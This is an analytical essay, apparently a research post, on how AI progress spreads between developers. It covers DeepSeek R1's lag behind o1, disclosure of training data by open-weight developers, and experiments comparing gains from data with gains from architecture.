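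DeepSeek still did not publish the training data. The revised paper lists the number of reinforcement learning problems by subject, with 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, plus 8,000 bug-fixing tasks. It also describes about 800,000 fine-tuning samples. Even with these counts, an outsider can't be sure which data went into which run. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each. The paper equates this to 1.6 passes through the training set, which implies a set of about 208,000 problems, but the reasoning problems it lists total fewer than 90,000. The list may describe a different stage of training, but nobody outside DeepSeek can check this without the data.

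Other groups soon built substitutes because DeepSeek had not fully released its implementation, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these attempts. The survey concludes that the substitutes reached comparable performance with similar procedures and fully open data. The best-documented project, Open-R1 from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, released its own dataset of mathematics problems.

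*How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, then the best result among open copies of R1-Zero. DeepSeek's original scored far higher, but it has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. The small model's score showed that the method worked outside DeepSeek, but not that an outsider could match R1.

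These projects also reproduced only the last part of DeepSeek's work. Pretraining on a large amount of mathematics and code had already given DeepSeek's base model many examples of reasoning, and reinforcement learning then made the model use the successful kinds more often. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the result partly to this hidden potential in pretrained models. A group that starts from somebody else's open-weight model benefits from that model's pretraining data without learning how to assemble such data. The quick replications are therefore good evidence that a published post-training method spreads within months, but little evidence of how fast improvements in pretraining data spread.

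### Fourteen months or four

DeepSeek lagged OpenAI by about 14 months if measured from the reports of Q\*, or by a little over 4 months if measured from the release of o1-preview.

The longer figure is closer to how long OpenAI's lead lasted. Shlegeris measures the secrecy the same way, counting ten months from Q\* to o1's release. But the reports don't establish that OpenAI already had o1's method in November 2023. Passing basic mathematics tests is much easier than solving most of the AIME, and Q\* may have been an early experiment that needed most of another year's work. In that case, the 14 months run from the start of one company's project to the end of another's. The figure could also be too short, because OpenAI must have begun the work before journalists heard of it.

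The shorter figure, four months, measures how long the lead lasted once rivals could use the product and read OpenAI's description. It depends less on guesswork, since both dates are public. It does not measure how much longer DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had used the model only internally, so it is not a reliable guide to how far a secretive company could pull ahead of its rivals.

The choice of end date also matters. R1-Lite-Preview appeared only ten weeks after o1-preview, so DeepSeek was training reasoning models well before January 2025. It released V3 a month before R1 and did not have to wait for a new pretraining run. The additional training accounted for about 5% of the combined cost that the company gave for V3 and R1.

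### Why DeepSeek caught up so quickly

OpenAI's announcement alone could have sped DeepSeek up considerably. Before September 2024, a developer considering a large reinforcement-learning run had to worry that the gains would soon level off. The announcement showed that they continued over a wide range of compute. According to Cottier, GPT-3 had a similar effect on DeepMind and Google. The ten-week gap between o1-preview and R1-Lite-Preview fits this explanation well.

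DeepSeek had nevertheless developed much of the method itself. It published GRPO seven months before o1-preview appeared, and the researcher who proposed the algorithm also introduced the rule-based rewards for mathematics. Academics had also been exploring related ideas. DeepSeek might have built a reasoning model in 2025 without any help from OpenAI. A remark by Shlegeris points slightly the other way for the industry as a whole. He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought. If that is true, the idea was less obvious than it seemed inside OpenAI, and employees of a leading company may overestimate how much their rivals know.

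The third possibility is that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had proof of distillation, as Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reports. David Sacks, the US president's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" in an interview covered by Fortune (2025). Neither disclosed specific evidence at the time, according to AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot* (2025).

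Hiding the raw chains of thought made this kind of copying harder. A customer could collect o1's answers and summaries, but R1 had to learn the long reasoning that came before them. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that its base model was trained on web pages containing many answers written by those models. The denial is also narrower than the accusation because it covers only reasoning examples. About 200,000 of R1's fine-tuning samples had nothing to do with reasoning, and some of them came from the set DeepSeek had used for V3.

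Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's examples. He thought the replications made it unnecessary to assume it had, because they showed that reinforcement learning alone could produce very high performance. This is a good argument that DeepSeek could have built R1 without copying, though it doesn't prove that the company did so.

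Most plausibly, DeepSeek already had the algorithm and the engineers, and decided to use them on a large scale because of OpenAI's release. Copied outputs may have improved the model's ordinary answers, but there is little public evidence that its reasoning depended on them.

Internal records could settle much of this. If DeepSeek's training logs contained long chains of thought that emerged from reinforcement learning before 12 September 2024, they would establish that it found the method independently. A sudden increase in the compute it used for such runs in the following weeks would suggest that o1 influenced it. Investigators could check OpenAI's account logs for bulk collection of outputs by people linked to DeepSeek, but they would also have to find those outputs in R1's training data. Similar phrasing in the two companies' models would prove little, since both could have learned it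 from the web.

Outsiders could test whether OpenAI's answers on the web contributed to R1's reasoning. They could pretrain one base model on pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and another on a similar mix of later pages, then apply DeepSeek's published method to both. If both improved equally, the OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's web data probably contributed little. If the second improved much more, some of OpenAI's progress may have reached DeepSeek through the open web, without anyone at DeepSeek trying to copy it. The later pages would also contain more human writing about reasoning and AI, so the experimenters would need a third model, trained on the later pages with the machine-written answers removed.

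## Open-weight models that publish the architecture and withhold the data

DeepSeek published R1's weights and training method but not its training data. Most developers of open-weight models do the same, for both pretraining and reasoning training. Architectural improvements are therefore fairly easy to trace from one company to the next through technical reports, while improvements in data are very hard to trace.

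Three reports show how much disclosure of architecture differs from disclosure of data. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the base model behind R1. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes one of the stronger open-weight models of 2026, made by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. *Olmo 3* (2025) serves as the standard of full disclosure because its developer, the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, releases data and code along with its weights. The Kimi models of Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, add evidence from 2025 and 2026.

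### What each developer disclosed

| Component | DeepSeek-V3 | MiMo-V2.6 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Equations and sizes | Sizes, with more detail in an earlier report | Weights and code |
| Optimizer | AdamW, with its settings | AdamW, then a variant of Muon | In the training code |
| Hyperparameters | Full schedules for learning rate and batch size | Batch sizes for reinforcement learning; no learning rate in the account of pretraining | In the training code and logs |
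| Token count | 14.8 trillion | 30 trillion (Pro) and 48 trillion (Flash), before mid-training | Countable from the data |
| Data sources | None named | Broad types, such as books and code | Datasets released |
| Mixture weights | More mathematics and code than in DeepSeek-V2, without figures | Tokens per stage, but no shares by source | Data recipes released |
| Filtering | One sentence on reducing redundancy | No description for pretraining text | Processing and deduplication code released |
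| Synthetic data | Procedure for post-training examples | Agent trajectories, without amounts or origin | Post-training datasets released |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Training method described | Selected tasks released with automatic checkers | Datasets released |
| Code | Training framework described | Reinforcement-learning framework released | Training, data and evaluation code released |

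The Olmo 3 models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion and the larger MiMo model, Pro, has 1.02 trillion. The institute calls one of its models the strongest fully open reasoning model so far, but it has few competitors. Complete disclosure is evidently possible for a capable model, but none of the developers here has tried it at the largest scale.

Moonshot discloses and withholds much the same things as DeepSeek. In July 2026 it released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and a technical report that is 47 pages long according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Moonshot's outline of the report, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 published as *Kimi K3开放日*, covers the attention design, the expert layers, the vision encoder, post-training and evaluation, but does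 not mention pretraining data. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that Moonshot has not released the complete training data.

### Rebuilding DeepSeek's latent attention

An attention layer lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. It consists of many "heads" that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of the earlier token's value the head passes on. While generating text, the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the key-value cache, can fill a chip's memory when the text is long.

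DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores a compressed version instead. Let h_t be the list of 7,168 numbers that a layer receives for token t. Each W below is a matrix that the model learns in training.

1. Compress h_t to 512 numbers: c_t = W^DKV h_t.
2. Expand the result into keys and values: k_t^C = W^UK c_t and v_t = W^UV c_t. Each gives 128 numbers to each of 128 heads.
3. Make one further key of 64 numbers, which all heads share: k_t^R = RoPE(W^KR h_t). RoPE applies the rotary position embedding.
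4. Compress h_t separately to 1,536 numbers, and expand these into a query for each head, with 128 ordinary numbers and 64 that carry position.
5. In each head, join the two parts of the key, multiply the query by the key of each earlier token, divide by √192 (since 128 + 64 = 192), and turn the results into weights that add up to 1. Add up the values using these weights. Then join the outputs of all heads and multiply by a last matrix, W^O.

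The cache needs to hold only c_t and k_t^R, or 576 numbers per token in each layer. Ordinary attention with the same heads would need 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768, or 57 times as many. Across DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, the cache for a text of 128,000 tokens takes up 9 gigabytes instead of about 512.

A reader can check that little is missing from the published architecture by adding up the parameters. The published sizes determine the shape of every attention matrix, which gives about 187 million attention parameters per layer, or 11.4 billion in all. Most of the rest of the model is a mixture of experts, meaning small subnetworks of which only a few process any one token. DeepSeek lists 257 experts in each of 58 layers and gives their width. If each expert has three matrices, as in most current models, the experts hold 656 billion parameters in total. Attention and experts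 therefore account for 668 billion of the 671 billion parameters DeepSeek reports, and the remainder is plausibly in the first three layers and the token tables.

Other developers have also used latent attention. According to Moonshot's outline, Kimi K3 mixes Moonshot's own attention method with a gated form of latent attention in a ratio of three to one.

Publication does not always make an architectural gain easy to use, as the history of the Muon optimizer shows. AdamW, the usual optimizer, adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters at once, at the price of extra computation. Its inventors published it in 2024, and Moonshot then applied it to a trillion-parameter model. *Dion3* (2026), which proposes a cheaper relative of Muon, attributes Moonshot's success to a lucky fit:

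- Older versions of two common software libraries happened to store the optimizer's data in a way that suited Muon, and newer versions have dropped it.
- Moonshot's model consisted almost entirely of small experts, so most of its matrices stayed small.
- Moonshot spread the model over its chips in a way that also divided Muon's work with little communication.

A follower with a different design or newer software would have gained less from the same published method. Xiaomi nevertheless adopted a variant of it, pretraining with AdamW and switching to the variant for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Earlier researchers had found that this switch could harm a model, but Xiaomi reports no sudden rise in error.

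### The missing half of the recipe

DeepSeek describes its learning rate schedule almost completely. The rate rises from zero to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps, stays there until the model has processed 10 trillion tokens, and falls to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ over the next 4.3 trillion. It stays at that value for another 333 billion tokens, then drops to 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ for the final 167 billion. Another developer can copy this schedule and avoid some of the search whose cost Cottier estimated for GPT-3.

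The same report's passage on data construction does not name any source of the 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek states that it raised the share of mathematics and programming data, added languages beyond English and Chinese, and refined its processing to reduce redundancy. The passage gives exact details only about format. For example, DeepSeek rearranged a tenth of the documents so that the model would learn to fill a gap using the text on both sides.

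DeepSeek discloses more about the 1.5 million examples it used after pretraining. For the reasoning problems, it trained specialist models on answers from an internal version of R1, then kept the best of the specialists' answers. Outsiders could read about this method in December 2024 but could not reproduce it, because DeepSeek did not release R1 until the following month, and even then it did not release the problems.

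The report's experiments have the same gap. DeepSeek trained a 229-billion-parameter model on the same data with and without multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict a token beyond the next one. Adding it raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 44.5% to 53.7%. In a similar test, DeepSeek's method for spreading work among the experts raised the score from 40.2% to 46.3%. The discussion of pretraining includes no such test of a change in the data. DeepSeek credits the improvement over its previous model to the architecture, larger size, additional tokens and better data together.

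Outsiders can therefore use a controlled comparison as a starting point for estimating the compute multiplier of multi-token prediction, but they have nothing from which to estimate the multiplier of DeepSeek's data work. DeepSeek's published budget of $5.576 million doesn't help, because it excludes the cost of all earlier experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as its predecessor, and credits two architectural changes and a communication library, among other innovations. The announcement doesn't break down this overall figure, so readers could credit architecture with gains that came from undisclosed changes to the data. Part of the figure may also fall outside algorithmic progress, since a faster communication library makes better use of the chips without reducing the arithmetic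 that training requires.

Citations show the same difference. Xiaomi credits Moonshot's team with partial rollouts, a way of pausing unfinished attempts during reinforcement learning and resuming them in the next round, and credits Muon to its inventors. A researcher can use the dates of the cited work to estimate the lag between a method's publication and its adoption. Xiaomi's description of its pretraining corpus credits nobody, so although the company may have learned a good deal about data from its rivals, a researcher can't trace this from the report.

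### Xiaomi's release of training tasks

Xiaomi departs from the usual pattern by publishing some of its reinforcement learning data as well as its method. It has released tasks in several domains, programs that check the solutions, its training framework, and a small 9-billion-parameter model on which others can try them.

Xiaomi also discloses that reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the Pro model, of which 43.8% went on generating attempts, 43.5% on updating the model and 12.7% on grading. Each step used 1,568 problems with 16 attempts at each, compared with 32 problems per step for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Grading took such a large share because graders not only checked whether attempts passed a test but also compared the successful attempts at each problem, so that the model learned to prefer better and shorter solutions. The Pro model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software tasks,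 rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during this stage.

A follower gains much more from this than from a formula alone. But Xiaomi calls the released tasks "curated" and does not say they are the full set used for the Pro model. Its experiments with the released tasks use the small model. Moonshot released less. Its AgentEnv runs such tasks safely and in large numbers, but a company that downloads it still needs the tasks themselves.

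### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A team led from Stanford University launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023 to score AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell to 40 from 58 the year before, and companies disclosed least about their training data and compute.

The fall in the Index's average score overstates the change in developers' behaviour by an unknown amount. The 2025 edition added questions about how developers acquire data, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The earlier score was also unusually favourable, because much of the previous rise came from companies answering the Index's questions, and less from what they would have published anyway. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) reports that the average developer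 revealed new information on 16.6 of the Index's points while taking part.

Companies tended to score poorly on data across all three editions of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, even as their rankings changed. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose from the lower half to the top two places. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues found a persistent lack of disclosure about the copyright status of data, access to it, and the people who label it.

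An open-weight release can come with little explanation. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta, which has become less transparent, published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4. The weights alone do not reveal training settings such as the learning rate.

The Index is only a rough guide to what rivals can copy, because many of its questions about data concern the public interest. A developer could fully disclose its licences and its handling of personal information while keeping its filters and mixture weights secret.

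### Why developers withhold data

Developers seldom explain in public why they withhold data, so the reasons have to come mostly from their situation.

Rivalry is the most obvious reason to withhold the data. Once a company has released its weights, describing the architecture gives away little more, but it can still keep the data from rivals. Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million, so Moonshot clearly wants to keep some commercial advantage from the model. If Moonshot published a good data filter or set of training tasks, a rival could use it in its own next model, and the Kimi K3 licence would not apply.

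Copyright gives developers a reason to withhold the training documents themselves. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A published dataset would let any author search for their own work. Xiaomi lists books among its sources but doesn't name any, so an author can't tell from the list whether their book was used.

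Purchase contracts may also discourage developers from publishing their training data. Developers pay specialists to write problems and worked answers, and buy copies of websites and programs for training agents. A supplier that hopes to sell the same material to several customers has a strong incentive to forbid them from sharing it. There is no public information on how often contracts include such terms.

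The size of a training dataset is a weak reason to withhold it. At about four bytes per token, DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens would take up about 60 terabytes, compared with 1.4 terabytes for the weights of Kimi K3. Hosting that much data is expensive, but the Allen Institute releases its datasets, and a developer could instead publish the code that builds a dataset from public sources.

Releasing post-training data carries a further risk for some developers. White House officials and Anthropic have accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, and by late July 2026 Moonshot had not publicly responded. Releasing the data could help settle the matter, but this would benefit Moonshot only if the accusation is false.

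Contracts and copyright can explain why developers don't publish their training documents. But DeepSeek and Xiaomi also left out the mixture weights, and a table of those percentages would breach few contracts and fit on half a page. The most likely reasons for withholding mixture weights and filters are competition between developers and the modest credit that researchers get for writing up data work.

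### The EU's summary of training content

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under a template the European Commission issued in July 2025, providers report the size of their training data in broad bands for each type of content, and the top band for text covers everything above 10 trillion tokens. They must name the large public datasets they used and state whether they licensed data from rights holders. They must also describe the content they scraped themselves and list the top 10% of domains by amount of material, with a lighter rule for small companies. Finally, they must disclose whether they trained on users' data, name the commercial models that generated synthetic data for them, and explain how they respected copyright reservations and removed illegal content.

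The summary is useful to rights holders, but a rival developer would learn less from it. DeepSeek-V3 and both MiMo models would fall in the same size band, even though one was trained on more than three times as many tokens as another. The list of domains shows where a developer looked for text, but the developer does not have to disclose how it chose pages from each domain, what share of the training text they made up, or how often the model saw them. The template also omits the prompts behind synthetic data and the tasks used in reinforcement learning. These omissions are deliberate, because the Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, to protect trade secrets.

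The question about synthetic data could matter more for studies of leakage. If providers answer it honestly, their answers will show which companies trained on which rivals' outputs.

### Whether secret data mixes matter

Buck Shlegeris says that developers of open-weight models keep their data mixes secret, but he doesn't think this is very important for outsiders trying to reduce the risks of AI. His view is reasonable, since outsiders can already learn a good deal from these models about how developers use reinforcement learning. The secrecy may matter more to a company that wants to match a competitor's model, and Shlegeris himself counts worse data among the handicaps of open-weight developers.

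DeepSeek's own tests comparing the base model of DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B give some indication of how much the training data mix can affect performance.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting varied text (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.9% | 65.2% |

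The two models predict general text about equally well, but DeepSeek's is far better at mathematics and programming, the subjects whose share of the training data DeepSeek had increased. A different data mix would produce this pattern. Multi-token prediction could also explain much of the difference in programming, because it added 9 points on HumanEval in DeepSeek's experiment while hardly changing the prediction of general text. It added only about 1 point on MATH, which leaves most of the 13-point difference there unexplained. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models differ in other ways too. An experiment that varies data and architecture separately would better measure the size of data gains.

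DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi all built strong models without a leading developer's published data mix to copy, which supports Shlegeris's view. Either a company with enough compute can find a workable mix through its own experiments, or it can get the benefits of better data another way. Shlegeris suspects that open-weight developers relied heavily on distillation, which could have given them some of the benefit of a rival's data without their knowing the proportions.

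His remark is also most convincing if "mix" means only the proportions, because a competitor who learned the exact percentages in DeepSeek-V3's training data would still have to find and filter the text.

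## An experiment separating data gains from architectural gains, 2019 to 2025

In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author published an experiment that varied training data and model design separately. In their small models, six years of improvements in public data saved considerably more training compute than six years of improvements in public designs. Gundlach and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite result, tracing most of a much larger estimate of progress to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and training text. The two studies measure performance differently and cover different amounts of compute, which makes their results easier to reconcile.

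### Seven recipes and seven datasets

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Dwarkesh and his co-author picked one public dataset and one published model recipe, which here covers everything that can produce an architectural gain. The recipes run from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They mixed years to see what a model built with a 2019 recipe learned from 2025 data, and the reverse.

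1. They set five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. The largest is about a thirty-thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3.
2. At each budget, they tried several ways of dividing the compute between parameters and text, and kept the one with the lowest error on unseen text from the same dataset.
3. They tuned the learning rate on a few small models and extrapolated to the rest. For OLMo 2 they used the values that the Allen Institute recommends for small models.
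4. They scored the finished models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests that mostly consist of multiple-choice questions.
5. They plotted score against compute and read off the multipliers. If the old text needs 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach a certain score and newer text needs 10¹⁸, the newer text has a multiplier of 10.

The experimenters compared pretraining methods by the models' test scores. Researchers usually compare how well models predict text, but a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data. Test scores are noisy in models this small, so the experimenters repeated each run on the main curves at least three times from different random starting points. They also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but only once each.

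### How much came from data

| Source of the gain | Multiplier, 2019 to 2025 | Multiplier per year | Range (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0x | 1.51x | 1.45x to 1.57x |
| Model recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x | 1.19x to 1.29x |
| Both together | about 15x | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x |

Dwarkesh and his co-author summarize this as 3.24x more gains from data than from models. That figure is 12.0 divided by 3.7, a ratio that grows with the length of the period. At the same yearly rates, it would be 1.2 after one year and 10.5 after twelve, although the relative importance of data would not have changed.

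Multipliers compound, so a fairer comparison uses their logarithms:

ln 12.0 / (ln 12.0 + ln 3.7) = 2.48 / 3.79 ≈ 66%

By this measure, data still contributed more of the progress than model recipes did, at about two-thirds compared with one-third.

Even the two-thirds figure is less certain than it looks. If the gains from data and recipes multiplied, a developer who adopted both would get 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44x. The measured joint gain is 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. The yearly range of 1.49x to 1.65x gives 11x to 20x over the same period, still far below 44x.

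This complicates the experimenters' claim that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. They base it on the finding that separate effects explain 88% of the variation in scores, but those scores all come from a single compute budget, whereas a multiplier compares different budgets. A better recipe could add the same number of points with every dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and still help much less at lower budgets. A model with 2025 data and a 2025 recipe matches the 2019 combination with about a fifteenth of the compute. If the newer recipe helps little in models that small, the joint gain will be less than the product of the two separate gains.

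Because the gains overlap, the benefit of each improvement also depends on which one a developer adopts first. If the experimenters measured both separate gains from the 2019 starting point, a developer who already has the 2025 data gains only 15/12.0, or about 1.25x, from the 2025 recipe, while one who already has the recipe gains 15/3.7, or about 4x, from the data. Data accounts for 92% of the joint logarithmic gain if it comes first and 52% if second, with an average of 72%. So data contributed at least half of the gain in these models, and a leaked recipe would have helped a follower with good data much less than the 3.7x suggests.

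### Why larger models might give different results

Dwarkesh and his co-author warn against concluding that work on models mattered little, because they think much of it made it possible to use large amounts of compute. Long training runs can become unstable, and large models can run out of memory. OLMo 2 has extra normalization steps that keep its internal values within bounds, but these may have little effect in a run too short to become unstable. Similarly, DeepSeek's latent attention saves memory, a benefit that a test based on training arithmetic would barely capture.

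Data filtering could lose some of its value in larger models. Developers now train some models on up to 100 times as much text as DeepMind's rule recommends for their size. A strict filter would leave so little text that developers would have to train the model on the same pages dozens of times. The experimenters say this works worse in practice than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

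Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, which is 10 to 1,000 times the largest budget in Dwarkesh's experiment. Those who ran the comparison claimed a 10x gain for their own best dataset, but most common web datasets were within 3x of one another. This could mean that data gains shrink with scale, though the comparison used different datasets and tests from the experiment.

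Other omissions probably make the estimated gain from data too low. Most of the datasets were selected from one web archive, Common Crawl. The experimenters did not test expert-written examples, text generated by other models, or newly collected sources, and they left out post-training. They think so much of the previous two years' progress came from reinforcement learning that studying pretraining alone can't show how fast AI is advancing.

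The results also depend on which datasets and tests represent each year. The Pile, EleutherAI's public dataset, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. It contains patents, legal opinions, computer code and scientific papers, which may help little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test could have reversed the order. The recipe from GPT-NeoX did better than GPT-2's at the four smaller budgets and worse at the largest. Progress was uneven, so the yearly rates are averages over 2019 to 2025.

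### The 22,000x that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain

A joint gain of 1.57x a year is low compared with earlier estimates. Ho and colleagues found an eight-month halving time, or roughly 3x a year, and Epoch AI now gives that estimate a range of 1.5x to 64x.

Small differences in a yearly rate compound into large differences in the total. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about 22,000x. They called this extrapolation naive and noted that their data contain no direct observation of a gain even half that large. Their confidence interval for the halving time runs from roughly 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, a halving time of 14 months would give a gain of about 200x, and one of 5 months would give about 3 million x.

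Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000x by measuring improvements one at a time. In each test, called an ablation, they replaced one component of a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with an older version, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

| Change | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalizing a layer's input instead of its output | 1.87x |
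| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer | 1.67x |
| Rotary position embeddings instead of the original Transformer's fixed ones | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer, instead of GeLU | 1.17x |
| A newer learning rate schedule | Less than 1.05x |
| Mixture of experts, estimated from other papers | Up to 2x |

These gains overlap too. The loss from reversing four changes at once was only 1.33x, against a predicted 3.55x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, and the swap would make the modern engine look better than it is.

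The changes tested in the ablations accounted for less than 10x at small scale, and improvements that the team took from other papers accounted for less than another 10x. That left more than 200x of the 22,000x unexplained.

In the forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a critic objected that the team had tested six of more than 40 innovations and left out DeepSeek's latent attention and the Muon optimizer. One of the paper's authors replied that both came after the period the paper covers, which ends in 2023. This is a fair reply about the 22,000x figure, but it means the ablations provide little evidence of how much design has contributed since 2023.

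### Two changes that matter more at scale

To find the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. For each type of network, they fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

where L is the error, C is training compute, 1.9 is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α are constants. The exponent α sets how quickly the error falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

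Given these exponents, if a developer gives the Transformer ten times as much compute, the LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times as much to match it. The Transformer's multiplier therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its compute. An early-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements hardly changed the exponent.

The other scale-dependent gain comes from the balance between parameters and text that DeepMind published in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this one without training new models. They took DeepMind's formula for a model's error and compared the best division of compute with the division that OpenAI had recommended in 2020. Their result gives these multipliers:

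| Training compute | Gain from the corrected balance |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0x |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8x |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4x |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.3x |

Following the old rule did almost no harm at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which helps explain why OpenAI's researchers could miss the error in small experiments. The calculation uses DeepMind's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues disputed, so the exact figures may be off.

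In the version of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues account for 6,930x of the 22,000x, with scale-dependent changes making up close to 90% of the logarithmic gain. A revision dated November 2026 lowers the total to 3,360x. This is the product of 352x from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, 3.7x from the corrected balance, and about 2.6x from everything else.

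### An extrapolation over five orders of magnitude

The LSTM runs stopped at about 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the totals apply to the largest models of 2023. Epoch AI calls this a heroic extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the extrapolation matters by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they kept the constant A fixed instead, it ranged from 17x to more than 2 million x, but the altered curves then no longer match the measured errors.

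The comparison with the 22,000x figure also uses mismatched periods. Gundlach and colleagues assign the figure to 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014. At the same yearly rate of 2.83x, the longer period would give about 93,000x. That would leave about 13x unexplained for the ICML figure and 28x for the revised one, instead of the 3.2x the team first reported. The close match was partly luck, given how uncertain all these totals are.

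The Transformer's steeper slope is the more reliable result. The team measured it directly over the range of its experiments, and the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total under each alternative assumption. Ho and colleagues had estimated a fixed gain of 7.2x for the Transformer, with a range of 3.3x to 45.7x. This gain made up only about a fifth of their logarithmic total. They had also warned that a fixed multiplier may misrepresent improvements like this one.

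### Progress without new methods

An improvement that helps more at larger scale can make algorithmic progress appear to continue after people stop inventing new methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay by a writer who says he has never trained a language model, imagines that the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, and that nobody invents anything in between. Efficiency measured against the LSTM would still improve tenfold, or by nearly 40% a year, only because developers bought more chips.

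How far this affects the estimate by Ho and colleagues is less clear. Their formula includes model size and the amount of text, so it could in principle account for gains from compute. But their preferred version uses the same exponents for every kind of network. Early models in such a sample are mostly small and not Transformers, while later ones are mostly large Transformers, so the formula can easily count a steeper slope as progress over time. Ho and colleagues also tried versions with changing exponents, which fitted almost as well, but the data were too noisy to settle the question.

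Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the baseline. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained on more compute than the last. The series' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x, which amounts to no yearly progress.

A rival developer already uses Transformers, so most of the measured growth gives the leader no advantage over that rival. The leader may pull ahead because it has more chips, but it has no secret that could leak and help the rival catch up. Calculating a lag from a yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore requires knowing how much of that progress comes from methods both developers have.

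### Beren's argument for data

Beren argued for the importance of data in August 2025, a year before Dwarkesh's experiment. He expects that a model as large as GPT-4, trained on the kind of data OpenAI used for GPT-3, would do much worse than GPT-4 on every test. Nobody has released such a model, so observers credit the improvement to size or to clever algorithms.

He also points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, as far as he could tell mostly from AI developers. Beren compares training on such made-to-order data to coaching a child for an exam, because newer models have been trained on what the tests measure, while older ones were trained mostly on random web pages.

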